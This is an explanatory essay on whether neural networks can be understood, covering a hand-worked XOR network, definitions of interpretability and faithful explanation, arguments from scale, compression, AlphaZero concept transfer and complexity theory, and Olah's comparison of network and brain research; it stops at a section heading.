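# Can neural networks be understood? Interpretability compared with human self-explanation

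## What it means to understand a network or to explain oneself

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small computing units. Such networks run today's chatbots, image recognition software and game-playing programs. People often call them black boxes, meaning that nobody can say how they produce their answers. One common reply is that people are also bad at explaining their own decisions. Another is that engineers can open a network, test its parts and redesign it, which nobody can do with a brain.

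Both the complaint and the replies depend on what counts as understanding. Researchers use *interpretability* to mean both how well a person can understand how a system produces its outputs and the research that tries to improve that understanding. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the branch of this research that studies a trained network's internal parts and how they cause its behaviour.

### Units, weights and training

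A single unit does only a simple calculation. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a *weight*, adds up the results and a constant called a *bias*, and passes the total through a simple function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). Perhaps the most common such function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. Weights and biases stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. Units are also called *neurons*, after McCulloch and Pitts's simplified 1943 model of the brain cell, although Jurafsky and Martin point out that modern language processing no longer draws on the biology.

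Units are arranged in *layers*. The input layer holds the raw numbers, each hidden layer computes its activations from the layer before it, and the output layer gives the answer. An image classifier might take in the brightness of every pixel and output one number for "cat" and one for "dog".

A training program sets the weights of such a classifier; nobody writes them by hand. A programmer chooses the number of units, how they connect, and a measure of error, and starts with random weights. The program then runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many times, on a great many examples. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey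 of mechanistic interpretability, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in pictures. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and whatever it has learned about cats and dogs is in them.

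### A network small enough to read

The difficulty is easier to see in a very small network. Suppose the network takes two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and must output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold unit cannot do this. Such a unit divides the plane of possible inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

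Two hidden units and an output are enough:

- h1 = max(0, x + y)
- h2 = max(0, x + y − 1)
- output = h1 − 2·h2

Jurafsky and Martin work through the same network, which they take from a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. (Their version also applies max(0, z) to the output, which makes no difference on these inputs.) It has nine parameters. The four weights from the inputs to the hidden units are all 1. The biases of the hidden units are 0 and −1. The weights from the hidden units to the output are 1 and −2, and the output's bias is 0. Here is the network on all four inputs:

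| x | y | x + y | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A reader who has followed the table has seen every parameter of this network and every activation on every input it is for, yet the parameters 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2, 0 may still look arbitrary. They become intelligible once the reader knows that h1 is the number of inputs that are on, h2 is 1 only when both are on, and the output is the count with a count of 2 reduced to 0. The −2 cancels that count of 2. This explanation also lets the reader predict the effect of an *intervention*, which means changing an internal value on purpose to see what it causes. Holding h2 at zero makes the output a plain count: 0, 1, 1, 2. Changing the −2 to −1 keeps the output at 1 when both inputs are on, so the network computes ordinary "or".

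The sentence covers only four inputs, and at x = y = 0.5 the network outputs 1 although neither input is on. Someone could also take h1 to mean "at least one is on" and h2 to mean "both are on", so that the output means "at least one and not both". This reading fits the table equally well but doesn't explain the size of the −2.

Trained networks can have a very large number of possible readings. For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on this same task and searched it exhaustively for *circuits*, sets of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. They found 85 circuits that solved the task perfectly on their own, each with an average of 535.8 consistent readings as a combination of logic gates. They also tested whether the network and a proposed algorithm respond alike when someone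 changes corresponding values inside both. Two rival algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they could be mapped onto the network in 159 different ways. In other small networks, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Any reading that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict and control a network, but having so many is a problem for someone who wants to know what the network is really computing.

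Lillicrap and Kording describe a gap between having access to a full-size network and understanding it. Researchers have every weight of a trained image classifier and can compute any activation, but in 2019 neither author knew anyone who felt they grasped how it tells a cat from a dog. In their view, meaningful understanding requires a description compact enough for a person to reason with.

Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, agrees that networks are completely transparent in one sense, since researchers can inspect all their parameters and activities. Whether something is a black box depends on what a person wants to know. But Thompson is wary of making compactness the test of understanding, because a theory that one group of scientists finds unintelligible may become usable as their tools improve, and the true explanation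 may be complicated. Thompson also distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding, which a wrong explanation can produce just as well.

### Four things "interpretable" can mean

People disagree about black boxes partly because they use "interpretability" to mean different things. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes several properties that the word can refer to.

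The strictest property is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. The two-unit network has this property, as the table shows. A weaker property is *decomposability*, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning a person can grasp. The two-unit network has that too, because h1 is a count. Large trained networks are harder to decompose this way, partly because a single neuron in them often responds to several things that seem unrelated.

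*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training method, not the finished model. One example is being able to prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. (This doesn't apply to the two-unit network, because a person chose its weights.) *Post hoc* explanation provides useful information after the fact without describing how the model works. It can be a verbal account, a picture that highlights the pixels that mattered, or a set of similar cases. A doctor who cites case studies to support a treatment plan is giving this kind of explanation.

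Neural networks do badly on the first three, and people who say so are usually comparing them with linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, with no hidden layers. Lipton argues that linear models only partly deserve their reputation for being interpretable. With enough inputs, nobody can run one in their head. If engineers have processed the inputs heavily, the weights no longer have an obvious meaning. Even a weight with an obvious meaning can be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Long rule lists and deep decision trees can also grow too large to follow, and a compact neural network may be more transparent than any of these models. Linear models do reliably have algorithmic transparency. So the claim that linear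 models are interpretable and neural networks are not is neither true nor false until someone says which property they mean.

Lipton adds that humans "exhibit none of these forms of transparency". To the extent that people are interpretable, it is through the explanations they give after deciding, and the process that produces those explanations may differ from the one that produced the decision.

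### Faithful and plausible explanations

That possibility makes it important to say when an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

The two-unit network shows that an explanation can predict every output correctly and still misdescribe the computation. Suppose someone says that one hidden unit detects "x on, y off", the other detects "y on, x off", and the output is 1 when either unit is active. This is a natural way to compute "exactly one", and it gives the right output in all four cases. But it is false, because both hidden units receive only the sum x + y, so neither can distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0). Comparing those four outputs would not expose the mistake, so someone has to look at the activations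 or intervene on them.

Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a program predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and gives an explanation, which a judge wrongly believes reflects the program's reasoning. No explanation would be better for the judge, who would then at least know that the grounds for the prediction were missing.

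Checking whether an explanation helps people make better decisions does not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input text. It highlights random content words for right answers and random punctuation marks for wrong ones. Users would put more trust in the sensible-looking highlights and so do better at their task, but the highlights would be worthless as an account of what the model did. This is why Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility (whether an explanation helps users reach their goals) as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

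Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. A rater who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and any other rater can only report how convincing it is. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, because an explanation that simplifies a model must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose and range of inputs. The one-sentence account of the two-unit network does well by that standard because it is exact on the four inputs that matter, though it fails on fractions.

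### Causes and justifying reasons

With people there is a further complication, because someone who asks "why did you do that?" may want a *justification*, which makes the choice look sensible, or the *cause* of the choice. For example, a man says he drives home by the ring road because it is quicker. It usually is, which is a good reason to take it. But last week he took it even though he knew roadworks had made it the slower route, because he drives that way out of habit. His answer justifies the choice without naming its cause. He need not be lying. If he believes his answer but made it up without access to the real cause, it is a *confabulation*. How often people do this has to be tested by experiment.

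The driver's answer can still help a passenger judge whether the ring road is a sensible route, but not predict which way he will go during the next roadworks. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a later paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, lists several uses of human explanation, including learning how something works, checking or correcting another person's understanding of it, and finding which part of a decision process to blame. It also lists "justification and persuasion", which depends least on getting the cause right.

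The gap between the stated reason and the real cause does more damage when nobody would defend the real cause in public. Lipton cites evidence that colleges often attribute admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality when these disguise racial or gender discrimination. Developers who train a model to give explanations that people like could reproduce this pattern, deliberately or not, on a much larger scale.

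### Three claims to test

The black-box complaint and the two replies to it can now be put as three claims.

1. Neural networks cannot be understood. Nobody can run a large one in their head, so the live question is whether its parts have meanings that people can learn, and whether a compact and reasonably faithful account of it exists. Lillicrap and Kording thought that for networks trained on complex tasks this might be impossible, and suggested looking for a proof.
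2. People are no better at explaining themselves. Brains clearly fail the tests of transparency that networks fail. It is less clear how often people's accounts of their own choices name the causes, and how often they only supply good reasons.
3. Engineering can make networks easier to understand. This covers tools for examining a finished network and also what Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design, for example training a network with few connections so that its circuits are easier to trace. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking the label "inherently interpretable" on trust: explanations from such a model have to pass the same tests of faithfulness as any others.

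## Arguments that neural networks cannot be understood

People who think large networks cannot be understood give five main reasons: the number of parameters, the messiness of the world networks learn about, the strangeness of what they may learn, the computing time explanations would take, and the number of rival explanations that fit. Each argument depends on a premise its supporters often leave unstated.

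### Too many parameters

The simplest argument is that no person can understand a large network, because it has billions of parameters and a person can keep only a few things in mind at once. *On the Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* (Thomson, van Stein and colleagues, 2023) mentions this argument before describing some progress despite it.

Both facts are true, but the conclusion follows only if understanding a network means keeping all of its parameters in mind. Nobody applies that standard to software. No programmer has an operating system's entire source code in their head. One programmer knows how the system stores files, another knows how it communicates with printers, and each can rely on the other's part while knowing only what it does.

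This works for software because the parts have jobs that people can name and affect each other in limited ways. Training does not guarantee either in a network. Thomson and colleagues point out that explaining one component of an image network does not explain the whole system and can miss how components interact. Single neurons are also often the wrong parts to study because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. So the number of parameters matters less than whether a network has parts that people can study separately.

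The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that logic and models of probability only appear easier to interpret than neural networks. Some people want AI to use them because their parts seem to have meanings already. Wentworth's example is a small causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model looks very easy to interpret, but its mathematics doesn't depend on the words "rain" and "sprinkler". The same equations could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. Replacing the labels with random strings would leave the model's behaviour unchanged,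 but a reader would no longer know what it is about.

For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world. Even if a variable is labeled "tree", someone still has to check that it tracks trees, which is the same task as checking whether a neuron in a network does.

One can object that people choose what a program's symbols stand for, and this is a good answer for small systems built by hand. An engineer who creates a variable called "rain" can also connect it to a rain gauge, and that connection, unlike the name, is part of how the system works. The objection helps much less with a system that has to recognise trees in photographs, because nobody knows how to write one by hand. The system would have to learn its variables from data, so no engineer would have chosen their meanings. Even in hand-written software, variables often come to hold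 something other than what their names suggest, which causes many ordinary bugs.

One reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with its main point but found the title too strong. If a probabilistic model can solve a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a network needs 5,000, it is reasonable to call the network less interpretable. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice, so the comparison hardly matters. The reviewer suggested the more modest title "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too", which seems right. Wentworth's argument is a reason to doubt that replacing neural networks with logical or probabilistic systems would solve the problem at scale, but it isn't a reason to think the problem has no solution.

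### A messy world needs a messy model

A second argument would apply even if people could hold far more in mind. In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) reasons that if the world is messy and complex, networks trained on data from it will be too. Elton draws on Lillicrap and Kording, who worked out the argument in terms of compression.

Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can never lose. Go has about 10^1600 reasonably likely games by their rough count, and nobody knows a short set of rules for playing it well. People have long written instructional books about Go, but any small set of rules leaves out much that would help a player improve. Everyday knowledge may be even harder to reduce to a few rules. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children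 and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. No general principle implies these facts, and people know things of this kind about roughly 30,000 categories of object.

Some experiments support this argument. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers who tried to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters. People could not understand even the shrunken networks in any meaningful sense.

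Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a middle-level description will work for brains doing complicated tasks. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, ignoring the individual atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past. Each brain cell, however, may be unique and may carry effects of the animal's whole life. Much the same could be said of the weights in a trained network.

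How strong this argument is depends on what an explanation has to do. Lillicrap and Kording set a high standard, imagining a language in which people could write a working image recogniser without training one. An explanation that good would have to contain most of the information the network has learned, and if that information can't be shortened, neither can the explanation. But people often want less than that. One sentence can explain how to look up a number in a phone book, even though nobody can shorten the book's contents. Similarly, an account of how a network stores and retrieves facts could be much shorter than a list of those facts. In a phone book, however, the entries are separate from the rule for finding them, while a network may mix the two in the same weights. How far they can be separated is an empirical question.

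Researchers have found a short account of how at least one trained network works. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes work by Gonçalves and Welchman, who trained a network to judge which objects in a scene were nearer, using the slightly different images that two eyes receive. This requires working out which points in the two images belong to the same point on an object. By tracing the sizes and signs of the weights, Gonçalves and Welchman found that the network mostly used negative weights to suppress false matches instead of looking for correct ones. This strategy is surprising, and it can be described in one sentence. However, judging depth is a narrow task, and Lillicrap and Kording already expect compact models where the relevant part of the world is simple, so the example doesn't tell us much about a chatbot.

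Elton's deeper reason for pessimism concerns how large networks learn. As engineers make a network bigger, its error on new examples first falls and then rises, as older statistical theory predicts for a model with too much freedom. Past a certain size the error falls again, a pattern called *double descent*. Networks this large can fit every training example exactly and still do well on new ones. Elton concludes that they work by interpolating smoothly between the examples they have seen, rather than by extracting a few high-level rules. Rules could still approximate a network's answers, but Elton thinks they would never correspond to what happens inside it.

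The weak step in the argument is the inference that a network that fits every example has no rules. Double descent is a fact about error rates, and several kinds of internal computation could produce it. The two-unit network that detects "exactly one" fits all four of its examples perfectly by counting the inputs and cancelling a count of two. (A person chose its weights, so it shows only that exact fitting and a simple mechanism are compatible.) One of Elton's own examples may also involve a simple rule. Radiologists find the L1 vertebra by scanning down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one. Elton's networks for this task were brittle, so Elton suspects they used some other method, such as finding the bright object just above the kidneys. If that guess is correct, a short rule explains the networks, though it is a worse rule than the one radiologists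 use.

### Concepts that people lack

A network might have perfectly good parts that mean nothing to a person. Nobody taught these systems to divide up the world as people do, so they may rely on concepts for which people have no words. The argument holds only if people cannot acquire the concepts they lack, which researchers have tested in chess.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the trained network's activations, even though nothing in its training rewarded human-like play.

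Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the concepts left over. They took positions where AlphaZero had preferred one line of play to another, and compared the network's activations along the two lines. They then looked for a list of numbers *v*, one for each activation and as many of them zero as possible, that satisfies

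v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations on the preferred line and z⁻ for those on the rejected one. The dot means that each number in *v* multiplies the matching activation and the results are added up. In other words, *v* picks out something that the preferred line has at least as much of. (They reversed the inequality for things that AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding.) Each such *v* was a candidate concept.

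The next test was whether a weaker player could learn the candidate concepts, and it eliminated 97.6% of them. The weaker player was an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions involving the concept. Schut and colleagues trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

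Finally, they recruited four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each grandmaster first tried puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, four per concept. The grandmasters then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no labels or verbal explanation, before trying new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

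| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

One of the concepts was to provoke a small weakness long before it matters. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a knight, which tempts Black to push a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place. The pawn move looks harmless, but it exposes Black's king enough that White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

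The lesson did not always work. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023, preprint) describes a concept about valuing space over material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples.

This is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned. The study had only four players and no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, but think this less likely because players at this level already do so routinely. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the players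 gained on 8 of the 13 concepts and lost on 2, so the ordinary standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3, and the gain is less certain than reported.

It's also unclear what the grandmasters understood. Schut and colleagues found it hard to describe what the positions for a single concept had in common. Someone can learn a pattern from examples and use it well without being able to state it or knowing anything about how the network computes it. So the study is evidence about whether people can learn *from* a network, which is related to understanding the network but not the same thing.

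The worry is sharper in science than in chess, because scientists usually need to state what they know. Mario Krenn, a University of Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a summary of a magazine article, Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and regards it as unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. This may already be happening, as Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") describes an AI model that found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, although nobody understands why it works.

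In that case the detector is what physicists don't understand. They could in principle understand everything about the AI and still be puzzled by the detector, or understand the detector but not the AI. But they can study, simulate and simplify a puzzling design like any other. Krenn thinks that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Newsroom America also reports a caution that the teaching method behind the chess result may not carry over to science, which has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that people "can't – or don't – understand". The evidence so far shows only that people don't understand some answers, not that they can't.

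### Questions that take too long to compute

Computational complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size, offers proofs, whereas the other arguments rely on judgement about what people can grasp.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, treat an explanation as the answer to a precise question about a model. For example, someone whose loan application was rejected may ask what smallest change would have got it accepted. In the formal version, called *minimum change required*, the question is whether changing at most k places in an input x can change the output of a model M, where k is a whole number and M's inputs and output are all 0 or 1.

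They prove that this problem is

- solvable in polynomial time for free binary decision diagrams,
- solvable in polynomial time for perceptrons, and
- NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons.

A free binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which each input comes up at most once on any path. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron is a single threshold unit. The multilayer perceptrons in the theorem are networks whose hidden units apply max(0, z) and whose output unit applies a threshold. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes large cases manageable. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most experts believe none exists.

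It is easy to check whether flipping k inputs can change the output of a single unit, because each input pushes the unit's total up or down by a fixed amount. One can rank the inputs by how far flipping each would move the total towards the threshold, flip the top k, and see whether the output changes. This method no longer works in a network with hidden units, because the effect of flipping one input can depend on the others.

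Barceló and colleagues prove the hardness by starting from *vertex cover*, a known NP-complete problem about graphs. One way to turn it into a network is to picture a museum whose corridors meet at junctions, where every corridor needs a guard on at least one end. The network takes a plan for placing guards, with one input per junction that is 1 if a guard stands there and 0 otherwise. It has one hidden unit per corridor, which computes max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are the inputs for the two ends. This unit outputs 1 if the corridor has no guard and 0 otherwise. The output unit accepts the plan if all the hidden units output 0. The network rejects the plan with no guards, and the smallest change that would make it accept is to add the smallest set of guards that covers every corridor. Finding that set is the vertex cover problem.

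This construction also shows why the result is limited as an argument against understanding. The museum network is completely intelligible, since anyone who has read its description knows what every unit does and why, and can predict the effect of changing any of them. One question about the network is hard to answer, but it would be just as hard for a person checking the plans by hand.

Some questions are hard to answer even about models that people call interpretable. Barceló and colleagues also study the problem of finding the smallest set of input values that guarantees the current output whatever the other values are. This problem is NP-complete for decision trees but solvable in polynomial time for perceptrons. Counting the inputs that a model accepts when some values are fixed is easy for decision trees and intractable for perceptrons. All three questions are harder for networks with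 hidden units than for decision trees, which fits the networks' reputation for being hard to interpret. But Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the definitive notion of interpretability, and they note that it depends on which questions one picks.

The theorem is a worst-case result. If the standard assumption holds, no fast method answers the question for *every* network and input, but a method could still be fast on nearly all the networks that training produces. Companies schedule staff and plan delivery routes every day, although the general versions of these problems are NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limits of their work and hope that others will find features that make real models easier or harder to explain.

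Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study questions about the inside of a network, which matter more for mechanistic interpretability than questions about inputs and outputs. A typical question is whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that, with everything else removed, gives the same output as the full network on a particular input. They find that many versions of this question are NP-hard, and that making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Many of the problems also stay hard under the usual ways of getting around such results, which are to accept an approximate answer or a method that is right only with high probability.

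Worst-case hardness doesn't rule out typical cases being easier. Adolfi and colleagues think worst-case analysis is still the right place to begin, since so little is known about what makes real cases easy. They also see signs of the difficulty in practice, where different search methods often return different circuits for the same behaviour, and many of the circuits are unfaithful. We would expect these failures if the underlying problem were hard, but badly chosen methods could also produce them.

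They also prove that some less ambitious questions are tractable. One is how to find a circuit, not necessarily the smallest, that works on its own and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. For a single input, a researcher can start with the whole network, remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, and put the last one back. The resulting circuit may include many unnecessary neurons, but it works, and removing the restored neuron would change the output. Research on better procedures continues, including *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

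### Many explanations for one network

The last argument is that a network may have no single correct explanation. The clearest example is the 85 working circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in one tiny network. They distinguish several sources of the problem: one behaviour can have many circuits, one circuit can have many interpretations, several algorithms can match the same network, and one algorithm can match it in several places.

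Having several explanations of the same network would make understanding impossible only if they contradicted one another and no further evidence could decide between them. Sometimes they are compatible. If two circuits can each do a task alone, one may be a spare, and the correct description is that the network contains both. Researchers can also look for the neurons that all the minimal working circuits have in common, which Adolfi and colleagues define as a *necessary circuit*.

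When two explanations do conflict, an intervention may distinguish between them. In the two-unit network, h1 can be read either as a count of the inputs that are on or just as a sign that at least one is. If the second reading were complete, h1 = 1 and h1 = 2 would both just mean "true", and swapping one for the other would make no difference. When both inputs are on, h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Changing h1 to 1 then changes the output from 0 to −1, as the counting reading predicts.

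But if the user only cares whether the output is above one half, 0 and −1 are the same answer, and both readings remain consistent with every swap of this kind. The number of explanations that fit therefore depends partly on how precisely someone describes the behaviour. Stricter tests will eliminate some candidates but may not leave exactly one, and both of the rival algorithms that Méloux and colleagues tested passed perfectly. They suggest, among other things, requiring explanations to satisfy several criteria at once.

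A related problem arises when engineers train several networks on the same data. Elton cites work on networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Pictures showing which parts of a scan influenced the networks' output differed between training runs, even when the networks were equally accurate and only their random starting weights had changed. If the pictures are faithful, an explanation of one network may not hold for another trained on the same data. This means more work, since researchers may have to start again with each new network, but it doesn't make any one network unintelligible.

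### Impossible, expensive or not yet known

Only two of these points show that something is impossible, and both are narrow. No person can hold a large network's parameters in mind, and if the standard assumption of complexity theory is right, no efficient method can answer every question of certain kinds about every network. The compression argument might show a third impossibility, for tasks that depend on huge numbers of unrelated facts. Probably no short description could replace the network on such a task, but Lillicrap and Kording offer this as a conjecture, and even if it is true, there could still be short accounts of how the network uses those facts.

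The remaining arguments from size and complexity are about practical difficulty. Explaining a large network may take many people or automated tools, and they may have to accept circuits that are larger than necessary.

The arguments about alien concepts and interpolation rest mostly on what is not yet known. Nobody knows what share of a network's concepts people could learn, and the chess study deliberately began with the easiest to teach. Whether large networks contain rules or only smooth blends of their examples is an empirical question about their internals.

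Non-uniqueness doesn't fit any of these headings. Even if interpretability research succeeded, non-uniqueness would still be a reason to be careful with the phrase "the explanation" and to state which tests an explanation has passed.

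## What can be done to a network that cannot be done to a brain

Choosing between rival explanations often requires an intervention, and networks are far easier to intervene on than brains. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists this among six advantages of studying networks. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, claims no expertise on brains, and brain research has advanced since 2021, but most of the advantages still hold.

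### Recording and wiring

Researchers can record every neuron in a network on as many inputs as they like. The recordings contain no noise, and anyone who forgot to measure something can go back to the same, unchanged neurons. Olah says it's not unusual to work with every neuron's response to millions of images.

Nobody has yet recorded any organism's full brain at the level of single cells, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used two new probes in mice, each with four times as many recording channels as the standard model. They recorded an average of 1,139 brain cells at once, or about one in 60,000 of the roughly 70 million in a mouse brain. Other methods can follow tens of thousands to millions of cells in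 small animals, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, but imaging is usually too slow to show individual firings.

Researchers can also read a network's connections and weights directly. Olah complained that even a complete wiring map of a brain would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Complete maps now exist for a worm and an adult fruit fly. For mammals, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025) presents a map of a small piece of one mouse's brain, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses (the junctions between cells). Researchers have proofread only some of the cells. Maps like this one help researchers tell excitatory cells from inhibitory ones, which weakens that part of Olah's complaint, but the size of a synapse in a microscope image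 is only a rough guide to its strength. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) gives budgets of $1 billion for mapping a whole mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one.

Many networks also reuse their weights. An image network can apply the same edge detector at every position in a picture, so researchers only have to understand it once. By Olah's generous count, the early visual part of an image classifier called InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct neurons, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million cells. Brain researchers can sort cells into types, but two cells of the same type aren't exact copies.

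### Designed inputs, exact changes and shared copies

A neuron that responds to pictures of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear or just fur. To find out, researchers start with an image of random noise and adjust it repeatedly to raise the neuron's activation. Features appear in the final picture because they raised the activation, although the result also depends on limits researchers set to keep the picture recognisable.

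Brain researchers now do something similar indirectly. They train a network, called a *digital twin*, to predict how an animal's brain cells respond to images, and then design images that excite the twin. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) describes one such model, trained on recordings of about 76,000 cells in the mapped mouse over 14 sessions. Olah doubted that this approach could establish causes, because a picture might contain something that excites the twin but not the brain cell. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports a test of digital twins in three more mice. For each mouse, researchers fitted one model to the animal's real responses and another to its twin's responses to the same images. The images designed with the two models were very similar. The similarity is reassuring,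 but both are models and could share a mistake.

Researchers can also change any part of a network exactly, whether by silencing a neuron, setting it to a chosen value or editing a single weight. Olah cites people who removed trees and windows from generated images by silencing neurons, and others who blinded a game-playing program to one enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Neuroscientists can switch brain cells on and off with light, and The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025) mentions new ways to manipulate ever larger populations of cells.

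The effects of disabling one part can be hard to interpret in both brains and networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain area disrupts a bird's song immediately because it upsets other areas further along, but if researchers destroy the area permanently, the bird recovers. Somewhat similarly, when researchers remove part of a network, later parts can partly make up for it.

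Olah's last advantage is that everyone can study the same network. Researchers at different institutions can examine the same car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 and build on each other's findings. Brain researchers have to combine data from different animals. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) covers 621,733 cells in 279 brain areas, recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. In 20 sessions selected from this dataset for *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, the probes reached only three to seven of the areas of interest at once. The closest thing to a copy of a brain is a digital twin, which anyone can rerun, but it reproduces the cells' responses and not the wiring behind them.

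All of this assumes researchers have the weights, which companies often keep private. Olah also mentions the ethical benefit that no animals suffer, but thinks it's worth asking whether networks might themselves deserve moral consideration at some point.

### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

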